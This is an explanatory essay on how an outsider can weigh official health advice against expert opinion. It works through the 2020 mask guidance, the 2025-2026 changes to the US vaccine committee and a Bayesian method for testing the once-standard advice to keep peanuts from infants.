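Most official recommendations follow the expert consensus, so an outsider can usually defer to both. But officials also ration supplies, try to influence behaviour and answer to politicians, and any of these can lead them to give advice that differs from what specialists believe. An outsider who wants to defer then has to choose between the officials and the experts.

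Knowing that both sides are usually right doesn't help her. Suppose a health agency and the main medical societies are each right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and make their mistakes independently. When they contradict each other, one of them must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. If the agency is right with probability a and the societies with probability b, then in a dispute

chance that the agency is right = a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + b(1 − a))

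If the agency's accuracy drops to 80% while the societies stay at 95%, the chance that the agency is right when they disagree falls from 50% to 17%. Fairly modest evidence about how a body now works can therefore be enough to decide whom to believe in most of its disputes with others, even though the body is still right most of the time.

### Masks in early 2020

On 29 January 2020 WHO advised that people without symptoms didn't need medical masks, because there was no evidence that masks protected them. Some American officials went further. On 29 February the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, urged people on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus". He added that whole communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist,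 told a television interviewer that there was no reason to walk around with a mask, and also mentioned the danger of a shortage.

Adams was making a factual claim (masks don't protect the public) and pursuing a policy aim (keeping masks for hospitals). The aim was good whether or not the claim was true, because a nurse who spends all day beside infected patients needs a mask more than a shopper does. It was also possible that a mask would help a trained nurse in a ward and do little for a shopper who keeps touching it, but the evidence didn't support the claim that masks don't protect the public.

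That evidence was thin. A 2011 Cochrane review pooled case-control studies, mostly of the 2003 SARS outbreak, and found that mask wearers had about a third the odds of infection, but most of the people studied worked in hospitals. For the general public there were about ten randomised trials on influenza. A review published in early 2020 put the risk with masks at 0.78 times the risk without them (uncertainty range 0.51 to 1.20). WHO could fairly say that nobody had demonstrated a benefit. But a result like this is about twice as likely if masks prevent a fifth of infections as if they prevent none, so it was weak evidence for masks. Adams had treated "nobody has shown that it works" as "it doesn't work", a mistake that a careless reader of the small Cardiff trial of folic acid might also have made.

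He had no expert consensus behind him either. In late March George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, told *Science* that Americans and Europeans were making a big mistake by not wearing masks. In April Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that masks were worth adopting as a precaution, since they might help a lot and would probably do little harm. An outsider who compared what experts in different countries were saying would have seen that competent people disagreed.

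The CDC changed its advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings in shops and other places where people couldn't keep apart. It cited new studies showing that infected people could spread the virus before they had symptoms. This was a good reason to change, because officials already wanted coughing people to wear masks, and now nobody could tell who was infectious. Cloth coverings also didn't use up hospital supplies. WHO kept its old position on 6 April and changed it on 5 June, while admitting that direct evidence on masks in the community was still poor. A review it had commissioned found large benefits but rated the certainty low, mostly because the studies were observational and came from hospitals.

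Officials had new data on how the virus spread, but the data on masks had hardly changed. In June Fauci explained that the earlier advice was partly due to worry about shortages. People who remembered only being told that masks were "not effective" could reasonably wonder which other factual statements officials had made to influence behaviour.

When officials facing a mask shortage say that masks don't help, their statement is weak evidence, like a company's favourable report on its own drug. It is still weak evidence when many agencies repeat it, if they all face the same shortage.

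### What later trials found about masks

Three large trials have since tested masks in the community.

| Trial | Participants | What researchers compared | Outcome with masks | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2020 | 6,024 adults | Advice to wear surgical masks outside the home, or no such advice | 1.8% infected | 2.1% infected |
| Bangladesh, 2020–21 | 342,183 adults in 600 villages | Free masks and promotion, or neither | 0.68% with symptoms and antibodies | 0.76% |
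| Norway, 2023 | 4,647 adults | Request to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks, or not to | 8.9% reported respiratory symptoms | 12.2% |

The Danish result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase, and the trial measured only whether masks protect the wearer. Few other people in Denmark wore masks at the time, so the trial couldn't show what happens when infected people wear them too. Participants in the Norwegian trial reported their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, which could easily have biased the result.

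The Bangladeshi trial is the most informative and the most disputed. Promotion raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic infections by about 9%. The reduction was slightly larger in villages that received surgical masks, and cloth masks showed no clear benefit. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data and pointed out that the two groups differed by only about 20 cases. Most of the difference in rates came from staff enrolling more people in the mask villages, and the staff knew which villages those were. If they tried harder to enrol households there, the comparison was no longer fully random.

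A 2023 Cochrane review led by Tom Jefferson pooled trials of masks against flu and Covid-19. The risk of confirmed infection was 1.01 times as high with masks as without (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). Jefferson told an interviewer there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied that it was misleading to conclude that "masks don't work", since the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slowed infections and the results were inconclusive. Both had a point. Many participants didn't wear their masks, so the trials are weak evidence of how much a well-fitting respirator protects someone who wears it carefully. But they are the right evidence for a government deciding whether to promote masks, because it can't control how well people wear them.

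They suggest that promoting masks has a small benefit or none. That undermines both Adams's certainty in February 2020 and Robert Redfield's testimony that September. Redfield, then director of the CDC, told senators that a mask was more guaranteed to protect him than a vaccine would be.

### How the US vaccine committee changed

With masks, officials who were themselves experts overstated a claim and corrected it within weeks. The American dispute over vaccines is different because the government replaced the experts.

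The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside specialists that has advised the CDC since 1964. Federal judge Murphy's (2026) *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* lists the laws that rely on the panel to determine which vaccines insurers must cover at no cost, which ones Medicaid pays for, and which ones the government buys for poorer children. States decide separately which vaccines schools require.

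On 27 May 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, told the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines to pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting the committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, and two days later he named replacements. The new committee then made a series of changes:

- In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September, as Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, reported, it voted 8 to 3 that children under four should get the chickenpox vaccine separately from the one for measles, mumps and rubella. It also moved Covid-19 vaccines from routine use to "shared clinical decision-making", which means that patient and doctor decide case by case and vaccination is no longer the default.
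- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave the newborn dose of hepatitis B vaccine to individual decision if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

The largest change bypassed even this committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11, after the president had asked in a memorandum for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries.

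Medical societies had begun to issue their own advice. In August 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published recommendations that differed from the CDC's, and in 2026 it began maintaining a full childhood schedule, which 12 medical and health organisations have endorsed, according to Parker (2026) in *WashU Expert*. Kennedy called the AAP's 2025 list "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that they might lose legal protection if they followed it.

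The AAP and other groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that they were likely to win. According to AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026), the order suspended the January schedule, 13 appointments and the new committee's votes. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 6 October, the chief judge said it was hard to know what harm that part of the order was meant to address.

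Murphy ruled that the January schedule was unlawful because Congress had given ACIP a role and the government hadn't explained why it skipped ACIP. A judge can reach that conclusion without knowing whether 17 vaccines are better than 11. The ruling is therefore decent evidence that the usual checks didn't happen, but only indirect evidence about the vaccines.

It also left the country with very little new official advice. ACIP hadn't met between the ruling and the October hearing, and had cancelled two meetings. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) described a newly licensed flu vaccine that had done well in older adults but had no CDC recommendation on how to use it. In June the government issued a new charter that, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), narrowed the committee's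 role in recommending vaccines. On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order calling for fewer routine vaccines, separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, and more spacing between vaccinations. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* described the order as a response to a legal setback.

By early September, four large medical societies had issued joint advice for the autumn without ACIP. As December 2026 begins, the health department is still taking nominations for new committee members, with a deadline of 31 December. The federal government and the medical societies are giving families different advice.

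### The reformers' reasons and the replies

Kennedy called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" in a statement quoted by California Insider. Financial ties are worth checking, and company-sponsored research does lean towards companies' products. But a 2025 analysis in *JAMA* found that the share of ACIP members reporting conflicts of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Even if the old committee had been too close to industry, that would justify replacing the members who had ties, or asking people without ties to recheck the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the replacements would judge vaccines better.

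The societies have their own interests. The AAP accepts donations from vaccine manufacturers, and paediatricians are paid to give vaccines. Advisers in countries where the state runs the health service don't share those interests, so their advice is a useful comparison.

The government made that comparison itself, and it is the reformers' best argument. Before the changes, the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than most rich countries, and children in Denmark, which recommends fewer, are not obviously sicker. O'Neill cited talks with health officials from Denmark, Germany and Japan. O'Neill's schedule made neither the hepatitis B vaccine nor the vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, routine for all babies. Denmark also omits both, but Germany and Japan routinely give them.

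The countries agree about what the vaccines do but not about which ones are worth giving to everyone. Before the United States adopted the rotavirus vaccine, the virus put about 55,000 to 70,000 American children in hospital each year but killed only 20 to 60. Whether to vaccinate every baby depends on cost, how many vaccines parents will accept and how bad a hospital stay is, as well as on the data. A government may legitimately choose as Denmark does, but it ought to say that it is making that choice.

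The right choice can also depend on the health system. Vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B protects babies if testing missed their mother's infection or if they are exposed at home. A baby infected at birth has about a 90% chance of lifelong infection. A country that tests nearly every pregnant woman and keeps track of the results needs the newborn dose less than one that doesn't.

Some of the changes have more support than the critics' overall verdict suggests. Britain had already stopped offering Covid-19 vaccines to most healthy children, and the AAP's own 2025 advice limited its universal recommendation to children between six months and two years old. The combined shot that includes the chickenpox vaccine causes about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 toddlers who get it as a first dose. The old committee had known this since 2010 and already preferred separate shots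 for that dose but let parents choose the combination, so the new committee's change was mostly to remove that choice.

O'Neill defended two later appointees by saying they would follow "evidence, not dogma", according to CIDRAP's *RFK Jr. appoints 2 vocal opponents of vaccine use in pregnancy*. One of them, Adam Urato, had written that when patients ask how doctors know vaccines won't harm their babies, the honest answer is that they don't. That is true if "know" means certainty, but in that sense doctors don't know that anything else is safe in pregnancy either, including skipping the vaccine and catching the disease. The other, Kimberly Biss, had said that miscarriages in her practice doubled after Covid-19 vaccination began. Several studies with comparison groups found no such increase.

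### The CDC's web page on autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The old page had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new one called this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies hadn't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading stayed, with an asterisk and a note saying the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee. Kennedy told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself.

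The reformers had one real point, that most of the research on vaccines and autism concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine or thimerosal. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, had said in 2012 that the evidence was inadequate to show whether the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine causes autism. Their critics could point to a Danish study of 1.2 million children, published in July 2025, which found that those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient in several infant vaccines, had no higher rate of neurodevelopmental disorders. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and the journal refused.

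But the simpler problem with the wording is that no study can rule out an effect of every size. Even the large Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could not exclude a very small one. "Studies have not ruled it out" would be true whether or not vaccines caused autism, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. A useful page would have given the largest effect that the data still allow.

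The page also shows why an outsider can't treat the CDC as one source with one track record. Between October and December 2025, the agency's name and web address stayed the same, but the sentence on the page changed on the secretary's instruction.

### How each side gathers its evidence

The usual ACIP process was slow. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, working groups met monthly for one or two years before regulators licensed a vaccine, and drew on data from health departments, insurers, universities and manufacturers. The committee then debated in public and voted, using a framework much like the GRADE form for public health panels. Choosing a member took about two years, but some appointees since June 2025 have joined within weeks.

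The new committee still met and voted in public, but its preparation had changed. Kennedy removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups, calling them special interest groups. For the January schedule, the government published an assessment comparing the American schedule with other countries', but Murphy found that ACIP had no part in most of the changes. The recommendations came from the heads of three other agencies, none of whom had a formal role in vaccine policy.

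On the other side, the Vaccine Integrity Project, a group at the University of Minnesota, now assembles experts to review the studies on particular vaccines and publishes its search protocols. Medical societies then use these reviews to write advice for their own patients. The American Academy of Pediatrics covers children, and other societies cover adults, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. Anyone can use the protocols to repeat the searches and check whether the reviewers left out inconvenient studies.

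Supporters of this arrangement acknowledge its weaknesses. The old committee could settle conflicts between specialties in one room, but now the societies have to coordinate. Jason Goldman, the previous president of the American College of Physicians, called the arrangement "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". The societies also rely on the same reviews, and several are plaintiffs in the same lawsuit, so their twelve endorsements count for far less than twelve independent opinions. Much of the reporting on the dispute also comes from interested parties. CIDRAP belongs to the university that houses the Vaccine Integrity Project, and IDSA Reporter belongs to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs.

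For most vaccines, though, the societies' advice matches the CDC's schedule of January 2025, the last one the old process produced, so an outsider who follows the societies is mostly following the earlier official recommendation.

### Tests that an outsider can apply

Four questions help to tell whether official advice changed because of the evidence or for some other reason, and none requires judging the science.

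| Question | Advice against masks, early 2020 | US schedule, January 2026 | AAP schedule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence report public? | Barely: officials cited a lack of evidence | Yes, a comparison of countries | Yes, with search protocols for newer reviews |
| Did advisers get their places for competence? | Yes | Mostly not, on vaccine policy | Yes |
| Do foreign bodies with the same data agree? | No | Denmark largely does; Germany and Japan only in part | On safety and benefit, yes; on the number of vaccines, in part |
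| Did the advice change because the data did? | The April reversal partly did | No | Little changed |

Checking for a published report is the weakest of the tests, because almost anyone can publish one. It becomes stronger if she also checks whether the writers set out their search in advance and listed studies on both sides.

Competence on the question at hand is a better guide. Of the 15 people on Kennedy's committee in March 2026, Murphy found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines. He accepted that many of the others were experts in their own fields, among them a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a heart specialist for children. But the mask advice came from thoroughly qualified people. Competence protects against misunderstanding the evidence, but it does little to stop an official from slanting a statement to protect supplies.

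Comparing advice across countries can reveal when shortages or politics have influenced it, because officials elsewhere may face different shortages and different politicians. This works well for questions of fact but needs more care for recommendations, because countries can agree on all the facts and still recommend different policies, as they do on rotavirus vaccination.

When official advice changes, the most revealing question is usually what new evidence prompted the change. In April 2020 the CDC could point to studies of people who spread the virus without symptoms. A presidential memorandum prompted the January 2026 change. The evidence need not be a brand-new study, because experts sometimes overlook old ones. Advice on clot-dissolving drugs and babies' sleeping position, for example, should have changed years before it did. A reformer who says the experts overlooked something can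 meet this test by citing a review that combines the old studies. Archived copies of official pages make the test easier to apply. After the health department rewrote its guidance on Covid-19 vaccines on 23 September 2026, CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* compared it word for word with the May 2025 version.

An official body may not even accept that its advice has to pass such tests. At a hearing, Murphy asked the government's lawyer whether a court could review a CDC policy that would encourage people to catch measles, and the lawyer said it couldn't. Whether or not that is correct as law, it means that official status alone doesn't guarantee anything about the content of the advice.

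All four questions assume that both sides are working from the same figures, and that assumption is beginning to weaken too. CIDRAP's *Vaccine recommendations and access, plus measles deaths* reported in September that the CDC had disputed two measles deaths recorded by Pennsylvania and removed them from the national count. Two deaths hardly change the case for the vaccine, but if such disputes become more common, an outsider will have to compare states' own records, and those of other countries, before judging who has interpreted the data correctly.

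## How to test a proposed exception

When officials and specialists give the same advice and a critic says they are all wrong, an outsider has no rival authority to consult. The critic is proposing an exception, a case in which the outsider should stop following advice she would normally accept. She can test the proposal without becoming an expert, but testing takes time, and most advice isn't worth that time.

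### Signs that a check is worthwhile

She can look for these signs before reading any of the studies:

- The committee cites no systematic review, and a search doesn't turn one up.
- The advice is older than the best data. The dates of the guideline and of the newest large trial are usually easy to find.
- Researchers or companies haven't published important results. She can look in the public registers for trials that ended years ago and never reported.
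- Comparable bodies had the same studies and gave different advice.
- A mistake would be serious and a check is cheap.

A missing review or a disagreement between countries is a reason to look further, because the committee may have overlooked something that would lower confidence in its advice much more than either defect does. On its own, such a defect is little reason to disbelieve the advice, since plenty of sound advice has the same defects.

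When the stakes are high and the evidence is easy to check, checking can be justified even if nothing else seems wrong. Other warning signs seldom matter if the stakes are low and checking would take a long time, such as a weekend spent on the evidence for a foot cream.

### How deep to dig

Karnofsky (2021) describes the most thorough kind of check in *Minimal-trust investigations*. The investigator stops relying on other people's judgement about one claim and studies the case for and against it, ideally until she can keep up with experts on that point. He thinks this takes enormously more work than reading both sides of a debate, and that most people have never done it.

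Karnofsky's main example comes from his early work at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People who argue for giving out insecticide-treated bednets usually cite a Cochrane review of randomised trials, which estimated that the nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the whole review and many of the trials. Some of the researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities don't do. The last trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

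Karnofsky and his colleagues then looked for data on how people use the nets today, visited distributions and questioned the charities. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. In at least one case, the malaria figures behind this claim were estimates calculated by assuming that nets reduce malaria. The case for nets held up fairly well, though with more doubt about resistance and use. Karnofsky says most of GiveWell's investigations of charitable programmes ended with a lot more doubt than this one.

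Since this is so much work, Karnofsky estimates that he still takes 99% of what he believes on trust. To decide whom to trust, he studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and relies on them for the rest. He prefers thoughtful, responsive people over those who simply agree with him, since he may have misunderstood the part he studied.

Some checks are much quicker. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes looks up the original words, and he has been surprised by how often critics misdescribe what people said. An outsider can likewise compare a critic's account of a guideline with the guideline itself. If it doesn't contain the advice the critic attacks, she doesn't need to check further.

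### The steps

Testing one objection to one recommendation takes less work than a minimal-trust investigation. The person doing it still relies on experts for most things, but she has to lay out her reasoning so that she and others can check it.

1. Write down the prior. She records how confident she is in the advice, and why, before studying the critic's case. She also notes what she would do differently if the advice turned out to be wrong. If the answer is nothing, she can stop.
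2. Find the committee's own evidence report. A press release or a critic's summary won't do. If the committee never published a report, she looks for the studies it cited.
3. List the studies the committee used and the ones it missed. She searches in neutral words, checks the trial registers, and notes which missing studies came out after the advice.
4. Look for the experts' answer to the objection. It may be in an editorial, a letter to the journal or a later edition of the guideline. If the answer is good, the objection fails.
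5. Estimate a likelihood ratio. She asks how often evidence like the critic's would turn up if the advice were right, and how often if it were wrong. She should allow for bias as well as chance.
6. Update. She multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, then repeats the sum with a higher and a lower ratio to see whether her decision changes.
7. Put the result to specialists. "Why did the committee leave out this trial?" is easier to answer than "Is the advice wrong?"

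### The advice to keep peanuts from babies

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised parents not to give peanuts to infants at high risk of allergy until the age of three. The AAP counted infants as high-risk if a parent or sibling had a food allergy (Kusari, Han and Eichenfield, 2018, *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*). It also told breastfeeding mothers of these infants to give up peanuts and tree nuts. Suppose an outsider tests this advice at the end of 2008, using everything published by then.

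She starts by estimating how likely the advice is to be right. It relied on expert opinion, and American heart committees kept about three-quarters of their strong recommendations of that kind from one edition to the next. A reasonable prior is therefore 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, though a committee can keep bad advice for a long time.

Next she looks for the committee's evidence and finds very little. Two Canadian medical societies later wrote, in *Dietary exposures and allergy prevention in high-risk infants*, that no convincing data supported the advice at the time. According to Kusari and colleagues, one study had found that parents of allergic children were more likely to report eating peanuts in pregnancy and feeding them to the child early. But these parents have probably thought harder about what their children ate, so they may just remember more. A large study in New Zealand had linked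 early solid food to eczema, which often goes with food allergy. The AAP reasoned that children can do without peanuts, so avoiding them might help and would do little harm. It was right about nutrition but overlooked the possibility that avoidance itself causes allergy.

Comparable bodies also disagreed. In 1999, two European specialist societies recommended avoiding peanuts and tree nuts only until the age of five months.

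The most important new evidence came in November 2008, when Du Toit, Katz and colleagues published *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence*. They compared about 8,600 Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, whom they expected to have similar genes. In Britain 1.85% had a peanut allergy, against 0.17% in Israel. After adjusting for age, sex, other food allergies and conditions such as eczema and asthma, the researchers found that British children had 5.8 times the risk (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.8). In a separate survey of 176 infants, 69% of the Israelis were eating peanuts by nine months, compared with 10% of the British. Many of the Israeli infants ate them in a puffed snack called Bamba.

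Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the two countries differ in more than how much peanut children eat. Nearly 16% of the British children had eczema, against under 3% of the Israelis. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment seldom removes every difference. They also measured diet and allergy in different children, so they couldn't show that the children who ate peanuts were the ones who didn't develop the allergy.

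A good way to look for a hidden cause is to check an outcome that the proposed cause shouldn't affect. After adjustment, milk allergy was only 1.3 times as common in Britain, which could be chance, so it gives no clear sign of a hidden cause. But British children had 8.4 times the risk of tree nut allergy, even though infants in both countries started eating tree nuts at similar ages. Du Toit and colleagues suggest that eating peanuts early also protects against tree nut allergy, because the proteins are similar. They may be right, but an unknown difference between the countries would also explain the result.

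The National Peanut Board, an American industry group, paid for the study. This is a reason for some caution, though a sponsor's influence alone would hardly produce a tenfold gap.

Then she looks for the experts' answer. FoodNavigator's *Early peanut exposure may reduce chances of allergy* (2008) quoted a specialist from an American allergy academy's committee on food reactions, who found the result promising but wanted randomised trials first. The researchers also thought existing recommendations should stay until a trial had reported, and their paper gave the register entry for one already under way.

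To estimate the likelihood ratio, she has to consider whether avoidance prevents peanut allergy, makes no difference or causes it. The figures in the table are illustrative. Before seeing the study, she puts the chances of these at 75%, 15% and 10%. She thinks a study like this would find such a gap 10% of the time if avoidance prevents allergy, 20% if it makes no difference and 70% if it causes allergy.

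| What avoiding peanuts does | Before the 2008 study | Chance of such a result | After the 2008 study | After the 2015 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents allergy | 75% | 10% | 43% | 1.1% |
| Makes no difference | 15% | 20% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Causes allergy | 10% | 70% | 40% | 98.5% |

If avoidance doesn't prevent allergy, the chance of the result is 40%, an average of 20% and 70% weighted by how likely she thought each possibility was. That is four times the 10% chance if avoidance does prevent allergy, so the odds that the advice is sound fall from 3:1 to 0.75:1, a probability of about 43%. If she had judged the result only twice as likely when the advice is unsound, the probability would be 60%. If she had judged it ten times as likely, the probability would be 23%.

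At 43%, the advice is no longer worth giving, because a body that asks parents to go to trouble for three years should think the trouble probably helps. The case for the opposite advice is no better, since she puts the probability that avoidance causes allergy at only 40%. The sensible course is to withdraw the advice, recommend nothing in its place, and run a trial.

The AAP had already come to much the same position in a January 2008 report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*, because it found no convincing evidence that delay helped. The report appeared ten months before the comparison of Britain and Israel. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* describes the report as a partial reversal, since the AAP didn't have enough data to recommend giving peanuts early.

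Du Toit and colleagues were more cautious, asking for the advice in Britain and Australia to stay in place. On the illustrative figures, keeping it was hard to justify, but dropping it may not have changed much. *Real-World LEAP Implementation* describes a large study in Australia, where health bodies also dropped the advice around 2008. Most parents there still kept peanuts from their babies for the whole first year.

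### The trial and what followed

Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues began enrolling babies in the LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy) trial in December 2006, before the AAP withdrew its advice. They randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months, with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them until age five (*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, 2015).

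Among infants whose skin test for peanut was negative at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut and 1.9% of those who ate it were allergic at age five. Among those with a mild positive test, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. *Complementary Feeding* gives 17.2% and 3.2% for both skin-test groups combined, so early feeding prevented about one allergy for every seven of these babies.

Allowing only for chance, a result like this is about 4,000 times as likely if early feeding halves the risk as if it makes no difference. That ratio is too large to trust, because a hidden fault in a trial is far more likely than one chance in 4,000. Parents knew which group their child was in, and the trial took place at a single site. But the researchers diagnosed nearly every child by feeding them peanut under supervision, and when an allergy seemed possible, usually neither staff nor family knew what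 was in the food. Only 10 of the 640 families dropped out. The last column of the table uses a ratio of 100, and even then the old advice is very unlikely to be right.

The trial settled the question for babies like those in it. The 2000 advice defined high risk by family history, while the trial enrolled babies with severe eczema or egg allergy. Extending the result to everyone the old advice covered is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one, because the evidence for avoidance was poor. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on eating peanuts without a break. After all the children in the trial avoided peanuts for another year, 4.8% of those who had eaten them early were allergic, compared with 18.6% of those who had originally avoided them.

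In 2017 an American government institute published an expert panel's *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues). The guidelines recommended that babies with severe eczema or egg allergy be tested first and, if it was safe, start eating peanuts as early as four to six months. Most other families could start at home without a test. Over 17 years, official advice had changed from avoiding peanuts, to no recommendation, to feeding them early.

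The new advice deserves the same scrutiny as the old. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used American children's medical records to compare those who entered the study in 2012–14 with those who entered in 2017–19. Diagnoses of peanut allergy by age three fell from 0.79% to 0.45%, but the researchers didn't know what anyone had fed the babies. Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025) reports that milk allergy fell by a similar proportion, from 0.38% to 0.21%, although the 2017 guidelines were about peanuts. Something else, perhaps more careful diagnosis, may explain part of both falls.

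Early feeding may also have been too uncommon to explain the whole 43% fall. If it cuts the risk by 80%, more than half of all babies would have had to switch from late to early feeding. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of parents had given peanuts before seven months, and 59% before the first birthday.

Studies in Australia and Sweden found no significant fall in allergy rates after similar changes in advice. The Australian rate went from 3.1% to 2.6%, according to InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents*. Ruchi Gupta and Hugh Sampson, two of the specialists who urged caution about the American study, helped write the 2017 guidelines. They had reason to welcome evidence that the guidelines worked, so their doubts deserve more weight than an opponent's would. Sampson still firmly supports early feeding. The trial remains excellent evidence that early feeding protects high-risk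 babies, but nobody yet knows how much the advice has lowered allergy rates in whole countries.

### How sure she needs to be

The peanut case involved decisions about whether to investigate, whether to keep believing the advice, and whether to do the opposite. Each decision needs a different degree of confidence.

Investigating advice can make sense even when it is probably right. Suppose there was a 10% chance that avoidance caused allergy, as in the table's starting figures, and that if it did, it harmed 14 in every 100 high-risk babies, as the trial later found. The expected harm was then 140 lifelong allergies for every 10,000 such babies whose parents followed the advice. That easily justified a trial of 640 babies, and would have done so even if nobody had compared Britain with Israel. A much smaller expected harm would justify an hour's reading by one parent.

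To disbelieve the advice, she needs the odds in its favor to fall below even. Starting from 3 to 1, that takes evidence against it with a likelihood ratio above 3. Deciding to check the evidence doesn't change the odds. People sometimes treat "this deserves a closer look" as if it meant "this is probably false", and critics of official advice benefit a lot from that confusion.

To act alone against the advice, she also has to consider what a mistake would cost. Let G be what she gains by departing from the advice if it is wrong, and L what she loses by departing from it if it is right. Departing makes sense when

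probability that the advice is wrong > L / (L + G)

If someone considering an exception to expert consensus would lose as much by being wrong as she would gain by being right, she needs to be more than 50% confident in the exception. If she would lose nine times as much as she would gain, she needs to be more than 90% confident, and if she would lose a ninth as much, more than 10%.

In 2008, a parent who knew about the Israeli children would not have had enough reason to feed peanuts to a baby with severe eczema. The table puts the probability that early feeding protects at 40%, which is too low to justify an exception even with equal stakes. Feeding the baby at home also risked an immediate reaction. The trial excluded 76 babies whose skin tests had reacted too strongly, and seven of the babies assigned to eat peanuts still reacted to their first supervised feeding, mostly with skin symptoms.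 A parent at home would have had neither the skin test nor the supervision, but could have asked an allergist about testing or about joining the trial, which was still enrolling. After 2015, with the probability at 98.5%, early feeding with medical advice would have made sense even if the harm from a mistake were twenty times as large as the benefit, since that requires a probability of only about 95%.

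### Checking only the advice one dislikes

People are most likely to misuse this procedure by applying it only to advice they dislike. Someone who resents vaccines will check the advice on vaccines, and someone who likes wine will check the limits on alcohol. They may follow every step and still end up with the opinions they wanted.

A finding can still be sound if someone had a bad reason for looking. If a committee left out a large trial, that is true whatever the motive of the person who noticed. Bias is most dangerous in estimating likelihood ratios, because nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose someone starts 75% confident in advice she dislikes and finds three pieces of evidence, each just as likely if the advice is right as if it is wrong. They should not change her confidence at all. But if she rates each as twice as likely when the advice is wrong, her odds fall by a factor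 of eight and her confidence drops to 27%. None of her estimates looks outrageous, and the arithmetic makes the result look rigorous.

Someone who suspects that expert advice is wrong in a particular case can start by writing down how confident she is in it. This helps a little, because she can't quietly lower her estimate later. It helps more to write down, before looking at the evidence, what result would make her more confident in the advice. If a large trial with a null result wouldn't have reassured her, a small one with an alarming result shouldn't worry her much. She can also apply each objection to advice she likes. If she rejects a vaccine because the trial was small, she should also reject her favourite supplement if its trial was small.

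Better still, she can have someone who disagrees with her estimate the ratios without seeing hers. If their estimates are 10 and 2, she should work out the result with each. In the peanut case, these ratios gave 23% and 60%, and both would have justified a trial. If the two results lead to different decisions, the procedure hasn't settled the question, and she should keep following the advice unless a mistake would do little harm.

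The most direct remedy is to choose some of the advice to check at random. A person who checks four recommendations a year could flip a coin each time to decide whether to check one she likes or one she dislikes, and record every result, including the recommendations that held up. Few people will do this, and those who most need to are probably the least likely to try. An organisation could do it more easily by having different people choose the recommendations and check them.

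People remember the peanut case because the advice was wrong, so it is not a representative example. Applying the same steps in 1998 to Wakefield's claim about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine would have given a likelihood ratio close to 1 from his twelve cases. The right response was to keep vaccinating while researchers tested the claim.
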